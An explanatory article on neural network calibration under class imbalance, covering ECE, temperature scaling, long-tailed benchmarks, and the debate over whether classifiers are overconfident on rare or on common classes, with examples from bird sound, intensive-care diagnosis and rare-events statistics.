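# Overconfidence of neural networks on classes with few training examples

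## Confidence, calibration and class imbalance

A neural network classifier learns from labelled training examples to take an input, such as a photograph, and give a probability to each category, or class, on a fixed list. The highest probability is the network's confidence in its answer. A hospital might send a scan to a doctor when the confidence is low and skip the review when it is high. That only works if confidence matches accuracy, and often it doesn't. A network that is right 70% of the time can have an average confidence of 85%.

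Training sets are also uneven, with thousands of examples for some classes and five for others. Researchers disagree about whether networks are overconfident mainly on classes with few training examples or on those with many, partly because they measure different things.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, the logit. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

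$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as cat, dog or fox, and produces logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network predicts "cat" with confidence 0.844.

Confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three would leave it unchanged, whereas doubling them to 6, 2 and 0 would raise it to 0.980, with "cat" still the prediction. A network can thus become much more confident without becoming more accurate, just by scaling up its logits.

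### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct, and likewise at every other level. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p$$

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, since a single prediction is either right or wrong. It also differs from accuracy. A network that guesses between two equally common classes, always with confidence 0.5, is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the classes apart.

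To check calibration on real data, researchers sort test predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots the one against the other. A calibrated network lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram has a blind spot, in that it gives no idea of how many predictions each bin contains. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights the bins by size and boils the diagram down to one number:

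$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is their number, and $n$ is the number of predictions overall. Take 100 test predictions in three bins:

| Predictions in bin | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Absolute difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
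| 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.13. The mean confidence over all 100 predictions is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.70, so the confidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is +0.11. The ECE is larger than the gap because the first bin is slightly underconfident, and its error adds to the ECE but offsets some of the other bins' overconfidence in the gap. A high ECE therefore shows that a network is miscalibrated, but not whether it is overconfident or underconfident. The signed gap is more useful in a dispute about which classes a network is overconfident on.

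ECE also depends on how predictions are binned. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used 15 bins of equal width. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions and warned that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased. Small bins are one reason. If a perfectly calibrated network makes ten predictions with confidence 0.8, eight will be right on average, but the number varies by chance, so the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence averages about 0.10 instead of zero. This problem arises quickly when ECE is computed class by class, because 100 test images of one class, spread over 15 bins, average fewer than seven per bin.

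### Temperature scaling

Post-hoc calibration adjusts the probabilities of a trained network with the help of held-out validation data and leaves the network itself alone. The best-known method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues brought to the calibration of neural networks and which Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, still calls the dominant one. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

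$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For the cat photograph, three temperatures give the following probabilities.

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. As $T$ grows without limit, they all approach one over the number of classes, here a third. A temperature below 1 sharpens them, and as $T$ approaches zero, the confidence approaches 1. "Cat" has the highest probability in every row because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't change accuracy, and it affects the confidence gap only by changing the confidence.

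To choose $T$, one minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the validation data:

$$\text{NLL}(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_{y_i}(x_i; T)$$

The term inside the sum is the log of the probability that the rescaled network gives to the true class $y_i$ of example $x_i$. A confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. At a temperature of 1, the cat photograph adds 0.17 if it really shows a cat and 3.17 if it shows a fox.

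Suppose the validation set consists of many photographs with exactly these logits, and 70% of them show cats, 20% dogs and 10% foxes. The network is overconfident, with confidence 0.844 and accuracy 0.70. Its average loss is 0.87 at a temperature of 1 and reaches a minimum of 0.80 at a temperature of about 1.56, where the network's confidence equals its accuracy of 0.70. If the network had been underconfident, the best temperature would have been below 1.

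Temperature scaling fits a single number, so the search takes a fraction of a second. But the same temperature applies to every example in the validation set, whatever its logits, so the fitted value is a compromise. Class-wise temperature scaling eases this constraint by fitting a separate temperature for each predicted class. Guo and colleagues also assumed that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution, but researchers studying rare classes usually break that assumption on purpose.

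### The overconfidence finding of 2017 and what came after

Guo and colleagues measured the calibration of what were then leading networks and found most of them overconfident. Later papers often repeat the example of a 32-layer Wide ResNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) gives the network's mean confidence as 87% and its accuracy as 72%, a confidence gap of 15 percentage points. The ECE was also 15.0%, as one would expect if the network was overconfident in almost every bin. Temperature scaling cut the ECE to 2.32% and left the error rate unchanged at 28.0%. LeNet, a much smaller network of 1990s design, got 45% of the test images wrong but had an ECE of only 4.85% before any correction.

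Guo and colleagues suggested that the overconfidence comes from training networks to minimize negative log-likelihood (NLL). Once a network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, it can still lower this loss by becoming more confident about them, but the extra confidence is not warranted on new images. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the test NLL got worse late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Calibration was also worse with more depth and width, less weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch normalization (a rescaling step between layers), though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images in every class, so rare classes cannot explain the 15-point calibration error.

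The finding is specific to the networks of its time. Minderer and colleagues found that newer designs, notably Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, were both accurate and well calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three still newer families (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's expected calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016.

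For a network like that, one can still ask whether the confidence gap is higher for rare classes than for common ones, even if both gaps are negative.

### Class imbalance and the long-tailed benchmarks

A dataset is imbalanced when some classes have many more training examples than others. The usual measure is the imbalance factor, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes hold most of the examples and many others have only a few each. In papers, common classes are also called head or majority classes, and rare classes are called tail or minority classes.

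Some datasets are naturally imbalanced. iNaturalist 2018, a set of species photographs, has 1,000 training images of its most common class and 2 of its rarest. More often, researchers create the imbalance themselves, which lets them control it. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia et al., 2019) created CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT by removing training images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 so that class sizes fall exponentially, with imbalance factors from 10 to 200. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (Liu, Miao et al., 2019) cut ImageNet down to 115,800 training images to make ImageNet-LT. It also split the classes into those with more than 100 training images, those with 20 to 100, and those with fewer than 20, and many later papers report results for these three groups.

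| Benchmark | Classes | Training images, largest class | Training images, smallest class | Imbalance factor | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 500 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 1,280 | 5 | 256 | 50 |

(The CIFAR rows show the versions with an imbalance factor of 100, a common choice.) Which classes count as rare depends on the dataset. The rarest class of CIFAR-10-LT has 50 training images, which would make it a mid-sized class in CIFAR-100-LT.

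The last column matters most for calibration. The training sets are long-tailed, but the test sets are balanced, with the same number of images in every class. This set-up is still normal, and *LIFT+* (2025) and *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) both use it. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, the 30 or so classes with fewer than 20 images make up about 3% of the training set but 30% of the test set. Calibration error measured on this test set therefore combines the effect of having seen few examples of a class with the effect of a change in test prevalence, the share of each class in the test data.

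One exception is *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025), which uses long-tailed data for training, calibration and testing. The better choice of test set depends on how the classifier will be used. Camera traps mostly photograph common animals, so a long-tailed test set resembles the images the classifier will receive. A balanced test set makes more sense for someone who cares about each species equally.

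Imbalance hurts accuracy. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-100-LT and got an error of 44.30% at an imbalance factor of 10 and 61.68% at a factor of 100. Part of that increase is due to the smaller size of the second training set, which has little more than half as many images as the first. Their experiment with film reviews shows the damage to the rare class more directly. They removed 90% of the negative reviews from a balanced training set, and the network trained on the rest misclassified 2.86% of positive reviews and 70.78% of negative ones.

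### Which classes carry the excess confidence?

If accuracy drops that far on rare classes, a network has to be much less confident about them to stay calibrated. Published accounts disagree on whether it is.

In *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020) found that networks trained on CIFAR-100 with 50 images per class were more overconfident than networks trained with the usual 500, mostly because they were less accurate. They expect the same of small classes within a single dataset. In *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021) also found that networks were more overconfident when trained on long-tailed data than on balanced data. Within a long-tailed dataset, however, they attribute the problem to classes with many or a medium number of examples rather than those with few, and they designed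 a training method that restrains confidence most for the largest classes.

The two groups may be measuring slightly different things. If a network mistakes a photograph of a rare animal for a common one, the error counts against the rare class when test examples are sorted by true label, but against the common class when they are sorted by predicted label. Even so, the practical advice conflicts. According to Zhao and colleagues, confidence needs reducing mainly in the rare classes, while according to Zhong and colleagues, it needs reducing mainly in the common ones.

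## The view that classes with few training examples are the overconfident ones

The argument for reducing confidence mainly in rare classes starts with the network memorizing their few training examples. Suppose a network is trained on 500 photographs of dogs and five of otters. Once it classifies all 505 correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, as Guo and colleagues pointed out. The loss doesn't reflect that five photographs show few of the ways an otter can look.

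The extra confidence carries over to new photographs, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. Zhao and colleagues argue that confidence on test images therefore approaches 100%, while accuracy still depends on how many examples the network was trained on. If confidence reached 100%, a class's confidence gap would equal its error rate. Cao and colleagues' film-review network would then have a gap of +0.03 on positive reviews and +0.71 on the scarce negative ones. Real networks don't reach full confidence, so one has to measure the size of the effect.

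### The half-undersampled CIFAR-100 experiment

Zhao and colleagues measured overconfidence on small classes by splitting the classes of CIFAR-100 into two halves. They kept only 10% of the training images for classes 0 to 49, about 50 per class, and left classes 50 to 99 whole, with about 500 each. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet (WideResNet-28-10) in the ordinary way for 200 passes through the data, without making the small classes count for more. The test set remained balanced, with 5,000 images from each half.

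In a companion experiment, they left the class sizes unchanged and gave each training image in classes 0 to 49 a 30% chance of receiving a random label. The confidence gaps below are derived from their figures.

| Experiment | Classes | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer images | 0–49, about 50 images each | 0.396 | 0.728 | +0.332 |
| Fewer images | 50–99, about 500 images each | 0.841 | 0.909 | +0.068 |
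| Random labels | 0–49, 30% random labels | 0.689 | 0.627 | −0.062 |
| Random labels | 50–99, clean labels | 0.768 | 0.781 | +0.013 |

The gap is almost five times as large for the cut classes as for the whole ones. The network was less confident about the cut classes, but still far too confident, given that it got 60% of their images wrong. Sampling error can't explain a difference this large, since it is below one percentage point for an accuracy measured on 5,000 images. The cut classes are also unlikely to be much harder by nature, because CIFAR-100 numbers its classes alphabetically.

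The random-label results rule out a simpler explanation, that networks are overconfident on any class that is difficult to classify. Random labels also lowered accuracy, but they made the network underconfident on the affected classes. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the network fits its training data. On this account, a small class leads to overconfidence because it is easy to fit. The network can memorise 50 correctly labelled images of a class and become very confident, whereas contradictory labels keep its confidence low, at least until it has memorised those too.

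How much the cut classes contribute to the network's overall confidence gap depends on the test set. On the balanced test set, the overall gap is +0.200, and the cut classes contribute 83% of it. If the test set had the same one-to-ten imbalance as the training set, the overall gap would be only +0.092, and the cut classes would contribute about a third. Someone who looked only at the overall gap could easily miss a gap of 33 points in half of the classes.

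Zhao and colleagues grouped the test images by true label, so the gap of +0.332 covers all photographs of a cut class, including those that the network assigned to another class. It doesn't show how far we can trust the network when it predicts a cut class.

### Reliability curves for each class

Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022) came closer to addressing that question in *Calibrate*. While building a tool for drawing reliability diagrams, they interviewed four machine learning practitioners, three of whom worried about how class imbalance affects calibration. To investigate, they generated artificial data with ten classes and 20 numerical features, of which half were informative and half were noise. They trained a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, on a random half of the data and tested it on the other half.

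They compared three levels of imbalance:

| Share of the largest class | Share of each of the other nine |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

For each class, they drew a one-versus-rest reliability diagram, which uses the probability the network gives that class, whether or not it is the highest. Suppose the network gives class 7 a probability of about 0.8 for 50 test examples. If 40 of them belong to class 7, the network is calibrated at that level. If only 25 do, it is overconfident about class 7. The diagram includes examples from other classes that the network mistakes for class 7, which would be excluded if one looked only at examples whose true label is 7.

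The largest class stayed well calibrated at all three levels of imbalance. As the imbalance grew, many of the curves for the other classes fell below the diagonal, meaning the network gave these classes higher probabilities than their actual frequencies justified. Resampling the training data to even out the classes seemed to make this worse. In simulations in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025), predicted probabilities also became more inflated as imbalance rose.

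Unlike the CIFAR-100 experiment, this result shows inflated probabilities for the rare classes themselves, and on test data with the same class shares as the training data, so a change in test prevalence can't be the cause. But it comes from artificial data and one small network, and Xenopoulos and colleagues present it as curves without a calibration error for each class. The curves may also be noisy. If the data had 10,000 examples, as in another of their experiments, the test half would contain only about 56 examples of each rare class at the highest imbalance. Xenopoulos and colleagues describe their case studies as starting points for hypotheses, which seems about right.

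### Rare species in bird recordings

Bird song provides an example of natural imbalance. In *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025) tested four models on BirdSet, a benchmark with training recordings of more than 9,700 species. Its seven test sets were recorded by microphones left in the field, and each contains between 21 and 132 species. Several birds may sing at once, so the models give each species its own probability of being present, and these probabilities needn't add up to 1. A model is overconfident about a species if its probabilities are higher than how often the species is actually present.

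Schwinger and colleagues called the 19 species with the most test samples common and the rest rare. The common species made up half of all samples. The second column of the table shows each model's average probability minus the actual frequency, over all test sets combined.

| Model | Signed error, percentage points | Rare species compared with common ones |
|---|---|---|
| AudioProtoPNet | +4.43 | More overconfident at low probabilities, less underconfident at high ones |
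| BirdMAE | +7.01 | The same |
| ConvNeXt (BirdSet version) | −1.09 | Still underconfident, with a slight upward shift at very low probabilities |
| Perch v2 | −0.91 | The same |

Only two of the four models were overconfident about rare species, but in all four the probabilities for rare species shifted at least slightly toward overconfidence. The view predicts this shift even for a network that is underconfident overall. Schwinger and colleagues warn that a threshold tuned on common species may be wrong for rare ones.

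This is imperfect evidence about training examples because Schwinger and colleagues defined rarity by the test recordings, though they note that one could use the training set instead. A species that seldom sings near the test microphones may have hundreds of training recordings, since bird enthusiasts don't record species in proportion to how often a fixed microphone picks them up. The training recordings also tend to be of single birds, made with a directional microphone, while the test recordings pick up all the surrounding sound. This mismatch may cause some of the miscalibration.

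They also found that ECE, when computed separately for each species, looked better for the less frequent ones, which seems to contradict the view. This surprised them, and they suspected a bias from estimating calibration with few samples.

That explanation is incomplete, because small samples usually push ECE up, which would make rare species look worse. A more likely cause is the large number of recordings in which a rare bird is absent. A model that gives every species a probability of zero in every recording has an ECE of 0.1 for a bird present in one recording out of ten, and 0.001 for a bird present in one out of a thousand. It detects neither bird, but it looks a hundred times better calibrated on the rare one. For Perch v2 and ConvNeXt, the ECE of a species rose roughly in proportion to its number of samples, as expected from models that mostly give probabilities that are too low.

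Text classification has the same difficulty. In *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) studied models that assign medical codes to clinical notes and topics to news stories, where most labels don't apply to most texts. They showed that the usual ways of computing ECE label by label can underestimate the error, merely reflect how frequent a label is, or leave many bins nearly empty. If each bin holds the same number of predictions, for example, most bins fill up with probabilities near zero, and the cases in which the model assigns the label may all fall into a single bin. They propose binning the predictions above and below 0.5 separately and giving both sides equal weight. Until someone does this for the bird models, the low ECE of rare species is weak evidence against the view.

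### Rare conditions in intensive care

The largest differences between rare and common conditions come from medicine. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained models to recognise 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from chest X-rays and health records. Each condition was a separate yes-or-no question, and the training set had 7,841 cases. They computed ECE for all test patients, then separately for patients with and without each condition, which amounts to grouping by true label.

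MedFuse, a model that combines the X-rays with the records, had an average ECE of only 2.1 percentage points over the 25 conditions. The average was 49.2 among patients who had the condition and 8.9 among those who didn't. The table shows five of the conditions, with ECE in percentage points.

| Condition | Training cases with it | ECE, all patients | ECE, patients with it | ECE, patients without it |
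|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other upper respiratory disease | 500 (6.3%) | 0.7 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 625 (8.0%) | 0.9 | 50.6 | 3.6 |
| Acute myocardial infarction | 675 (8.6%) | 0.8 | 86.9 | 8.1 |
| Essential hypertension | 3,467 (44.1%) | 1.9 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 3,547 (45.5%) | 3.4 | 12.1 | 4.0 |

The pattern holds beyond these five. For each of the eight conditions that occurred in fewer than 13% of training cases, the ECE among patients who had the condition was above 41. For the three conditions that occurred in more than 40%, it was between 12 and 13.

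Among patients who have the condition, the overconfidence has to come from those for whom the model confidently predicts "absent". Lechuga López and colleagues attribute it to overconfidence in positive predictions, but "present" is the correct answer for all of these patients, so the model can't be too confident in it on average.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a high ECE among patients who have a rare disease. A model could give every patient the same 6.3% probability of upper respiratory disease, which is the disease's share of the training cases. It would then predict "absent" with confidence 0.937 every time. If the disease is equally common among test patients, the model would be right 93.7% of the time, and its ECE over all patients would be zero. But it would be wrong about every patient who has the disease, so its ECE among them would be 93.7. MedFuse's ECE among these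 patients is 92.1, which is barely better and mostly shows that the model can hardly identify them.

The number of training examples doesn't fully explain the miscalibration, either. Acute cerebrovascular disease (mostly strokes) and acute myocardial infarction (heart attacks) had similar numbers of training cases, but the ECE for patients with the condition was 50.6 for cerebrovascular disease and 86.9 for heart attacks. MedFuse was better at recognising cerebrovascular disease. Given a random patient with the condition and a random patient without it, the model assigns the higher probability to the one who has it 86% of the time for cerebrovascular disease and 71% of the time for heart attacks. A rare condition that leaves clear traces in the data may be less prone to miscalibration than a somewhat more common one that doesn't.

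Like Zhao and colleagues' experiment, these results support the view in the sense that models give wrong answers with far too much confidence on cases that belong to a rare class. They don't show that a model is too confident when it reports a rare condition. The curves of Xenopoulos and colleagues and the two overconfident bird models are better evidence for that claim, but there is less of it.

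### What is at stake in a rare diagnosis

Suppose a hospital uses a network to sort scans into diagnoses and sends every scan with a confidence below 0.6 to a doctor. If the network performs on a rare disease as Zhao and colleagues' network did on its cut classes, it misreads the scans of about 60 of every 100 patients with the disease. If its confidence averaged 0.40 across all 100 patients, matching its accuracy, most of their scans would probably go to a doctor. With an average of 0.73, many of them won't, and the review will miss mistakes it is meant to catch.

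Lechuga López and colleagues found signs of this in their intensive-care data. They sent the models' least certain cases to a human and measured how well the models did on the rest. For many conditions, performance stagnated or fell as more of the uncertain cases were removed, when it should have improved. It tended to be worse for conditions with a higher ECE among the patients who had them. For acute cerebrovascular disease, the chance of ranking a patient with the condition above one without it fell from 86% to an average of 56% over the range of review thresholds, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the fall comes from extreme thresholds, which leave a very unbalanced set of cases. Still, a hospital that looked only at the overall ECE of 0.9 would have expected the review to improve performance.

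Overconfident predictions of a rare class can also cause harm. If a network reports a rare cancer with confidence 0.9 but is right only half the time, a doctor who trusts that number may order a biopsy too readily. The hospital can at least identify these predictions, because they all name the same disease, and lower their confidence. It can't do the same for patients whose rare disease the network missed, because their scans are mixed in with thousands of others that the network labelled with a common diagnosis.

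## The view that classes with many training examples are the overconfident ones

In *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, Chen and Su (2023) claim that networks trained on long-tailed data are more overconfident on the common classes when the test set is balanced. For example, when a network misses a patient's rare disease, it wrongly gives that patient a common diagnosis. Enough of these mistakes will make the common diagnosis less reliable than the network's confidence suggests. The best argument for the claim applies even to a network that has learned its training data perfectly, and it doesn't involve memorization.

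### How training frequencies inflate the common classes

Suppose 90% of the training photographs show dogs and 10% show otters. Some show a blurry, wet brown animal and are equally typical of both classes. Nine in ten of these blurry photographs show dogs, so a network that minimises its loss should give "dog" a probability of 0.9. That probability is correct as long as dogs remain nine times as common. On a balanced test set, however, half of the blurry photographs show otters. The network still predicts "dog" with confidence 0.9, but it is right only half the time.

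Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If $x$ is a photograph and $\pi$ is a class's share of the data, then

$$\frac{P(\text{otter} \mid x)}{P(\text{dog} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{otter})}{P(x \mid \text{dog})} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{otter}}}{\pi_{\text{dog}}}$$

The first factor on the right measures how much better the photograph fits otters than dogs, and is the same in both datasets. The second factor is 1/9 in the training set and 1 in the balanced test set. A network that learned the training probabilities exactly would perform as follows on the balanced test set.

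| How well the photograph fits otters, compared with dogs | Prediction and confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth as well | Dog, 0.988 | 0.900 | +0.088 |
| Equally well | Dog, 0.900 | 0.500 | +0.400 |
| 3 times as well | Dog, 0.750 | 0.250 | +0.500 |
| 27 times as well | Otter, 0.750 | 0.964 | −0.214 |
| 81 times as well | Otter, 0.900 | 0.988 | −0.088 |

The network is overconfident when it predicts the common class and underconfident when it predicts the rare one. If the test set had the same class shares as the training set, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be zero in every row.

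Statisticians have known how to correct for this since the 1970s. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the formula for logistic regression, a simple model that computes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. One fits the model in the usual way and then subtracts the following amount from the constant:

$$\ln\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\right)\left(\frac{\bar{y}}{1-\bar{y}}\right)\right]$$

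Here $\bar{y}$ is the outcome's share of the training data and $\tau$ is its share of the cases the model will be applied to. Otters make up 10% of the training data and 50% of those cases, so the amount is −2.20. Subtracting it raises the logit for "otter" by 2.20, which multiplies the odds by nine and cancels the factor of 1/9.

### A test on TabPFN

Real networks may not learn the training frequencies so accurately. The clearest evidence that some do comes from McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*. They studied TabPFN-2.5, a network for tabular data that its developers pretrain on many synthetic datasets. It classifies a new case using a set of labelled examples, called the context, without changing its weights. The experimenters could therefore vary the class shares in the context without retraining,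 which rules out long training on a few examples as the cause of any miscalibration.

The experiments used 11 two-class datasets and gave the network contexts of 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. The rare class made up between 5% and 50% of each context, while the test set always had 500 examples of each class. With a balanced context, the network was well calibrated on average. The smaller the rare class's share, the more the probabilities favoured the common class. The calibration curves group test examples by the predicted probability of a class and compare that probability with the class's actual frequency in the group, so the result doesn't come from sorting the examples by true label.

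McDowell and colleagues then moved the decision threshold. In the otter example, a photograph that fits both animals equally well gets an otter probability of 0.1, which is the otters' share of the training set. Someone who cares equally about both animals should therefore predict "otter" at any probability above 0.1, rather than above 0.5. If TabPFN's bias comes from the class shares, the best threshold should equal the rare class's share of the context. In a dataset of chess endgames, the best threshold stayed close to that share as it varied from 5% to 50%.

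The same threshold worked well on the other datasets. The table shows averages over all 11, with rare-class shares between 5% and 30%.

| Threshold | Mean accuracy of the two classes | Accuracy of the worse class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.0% | 44.6% |
| Rare class's share of the context | 79.3% | 72.9% |

That strongly supports the mechanism, though class shares don't explain everything. Imbalance also made the network worse at telling the two classes apart, and changing the decision threshold can't fix that. McDowell and colleagues didn't use an imbalanced test set, which would have shown directly whether the bias towards the common class disappears when the test shares match those of the context.

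### Evidence from long-tailed image benchmarks

Researchers usually cite the image classification papers for this view, but the evidence in them is less direct. Chen and Su trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10-LT and drew reliability diagrams for a long-tailed validation set, the balanced test set, and the test set after temperature scaling. The network was more overconfident on the balanced test set than on the validation set. Temperature scaling reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it. The ECE on the balanced test set was 8.4% at an imbalance factor of 10, 17.4% at 50, and 21.8% at 100.

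We would expect these results if the network had learned the training frequencies, but also if rare classes were the overconfident ones. Each diagram pools all ten classes, and Chen and Su don't report a confidence gap for each class or group of classes. A balanced test set contains far more images of rare classes than a long-tailed validation set does, so if the network is badly overconfident on those images, the pooled overconfidence rises too, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Chen and Su write that such networks generalize well on common classes and easily overfit rare ones, which sounds more like the opposing view.

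The increase with the imbalance factor could also come from the size of the training set. CIFAR-10-LT has about 40% fewer training images at a factor of 100 than at a factor of 10, and a smaller training set may raise overconfidence even without more imbalance.

The paper's derivation also fits the claim poorly. Chen and Su's correction is a temperature fitted with extra weight on some rare-class examples. To derive it, they assume that a given image has the same class probabilities in the long-tailed and the balanced data. The blurry animal would then have the same probability of being a dog in both, but that probability is 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. Under their assumption, a network that had learned the correct probabilities from long-tailed data would also be correct on the balanced test set and wouldn't inflate the common classes. The assumption is reasonable if nearly every photograph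 clearly belongs to one class, but then the training frequencies hardly matter.

*Dual-Branch Temperature Scaling Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) plots the temperature each class would need for calibration, from the most common class to the rarest. The temperatures fall as the classes get rarer. A higher temperature lowers confidence more, so the plot suggests that the common classes are more overconfident. According to the paper, the difference is large, but class size isn't the only influence, since some classes are harder to learn or easier to confuse with others.

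Unfortunately, it's unclear how to read the plot. The caption describes the temperature as the number that brings a class's average logit into line with its accuracy. It doesn't name the dataset, and neither the caption nor the text explains whether a class's images are those that belong to it or those that the network assigned to it. The second seems more likely. Networks misclassify most images that belong to very rare classes, often with fairly high confidence, so bringing that confidence down to the accuracy would take a high temperature for the rare classes, and the curve would probably slope the other way. (A third possibility is that the average is over the logit of the true class instead of the highest logit. In that case, the plot doesn't measure confidence at all.)

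Islam, Seenivasan and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, give a reason why training would favour common classes. A network lowers its training loss mostly by doing well on the classes that contribute most of the examples. If some photographs could belong either to a class with 500 training images or to one with 5, shifting a little probability towards the larger class will usually lower the total loss, because it reduces the loss on many more images than it increases it on.

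Islam and colleagues don't mention that the shift lowers the total training loss only until the probabilities match the training frequencies. Beyond that point, the extra loss on the few rare images outweighs the reduction on the many common ones. As in the otter example, the argument therefore predicts overconfidence on a balanced test set but not on one with the same class shares as the training set.

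As evidence, Islam and colleagues plot the confidence for each class of CIFAR-100-LT against its frequency. They don't subtract the accuracy, so the plot doesn't show which classes are overconfident, and they don't say whether they group images by true or predicted label. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, mean confidence was also higher for the large classes, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was much larger for the small ones. Islam and colleagues also propose a correction that uses higher temperatures for more common classes. It gave a lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling on all three of their long-tailed datasets, which is better, though indirect, evidence for their view.

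### Underestimated rare events

So far, the case depends on class shares changing between training and testing. Older research in statistics suggests that models can underestimate rare outcomes even without such a change.

The political scientists King and Zeng argue that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events. Their main example is war. In their dataset, which covers pairs of countries in each year since the Second World War, only 1,042 of the 303,814 entries (0.34%) are pairs at war. The hundreds of thousands of peaceful pairs give a very good estimate of how warlike a pair can look and still stay at peace. The few wars give a much worse estimate of how peaceful a pair can look and still go to war, because the most peaceful-looking case in a small sample is rarely as extreme as the most peaceful-looking case that could occur. The model therefore places the boundary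 between peace and war too far towards war.

For a model with one input whose weight is already known, they derive an approximate size for the error in the constant:

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\bar{\pi} - 0.5}{n\,\bar{\pi}\,(1-\bar{\pi})}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average probability of the event. The bias is negative when the event is rare, so the estimated probabilities are too low. For very rare events, the bias is about −1 divided by twice the number of events. With 5 events, the estimated odds are about 10% too low, and with 20 events, about 2.5% too low.

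The total number of cases has dropped out, which agrees with Allison's argument in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (2012) that the problem is having few cases of the rarer outcome, not rarity itself. He considers 20 events in 1,000 cases a problem, but says 200 in 10,000 may be fine and 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty, although the share is 2% each time. If the same were true of neural networks, a class with 1,000 examples would be safe even in a dataset where other classes had a million.

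King and Zeng also ran simulations with 100 to 20,000 cases, using 1,000 artificial datasets for each setting. They compared the probabilities from ordinary logistic regression with those from their corrected method and recorded the largest difference over a wide range of inputs.

| Share of events | Number of cases | Largest difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 500 | About 3 |
| 2.8% | 2,000 | About 1 |
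| 1.1% | 500 | About 4 |
| 1.1% | 2,000 | About 2 |
| 0.15% | 20,000 | 1.8 |

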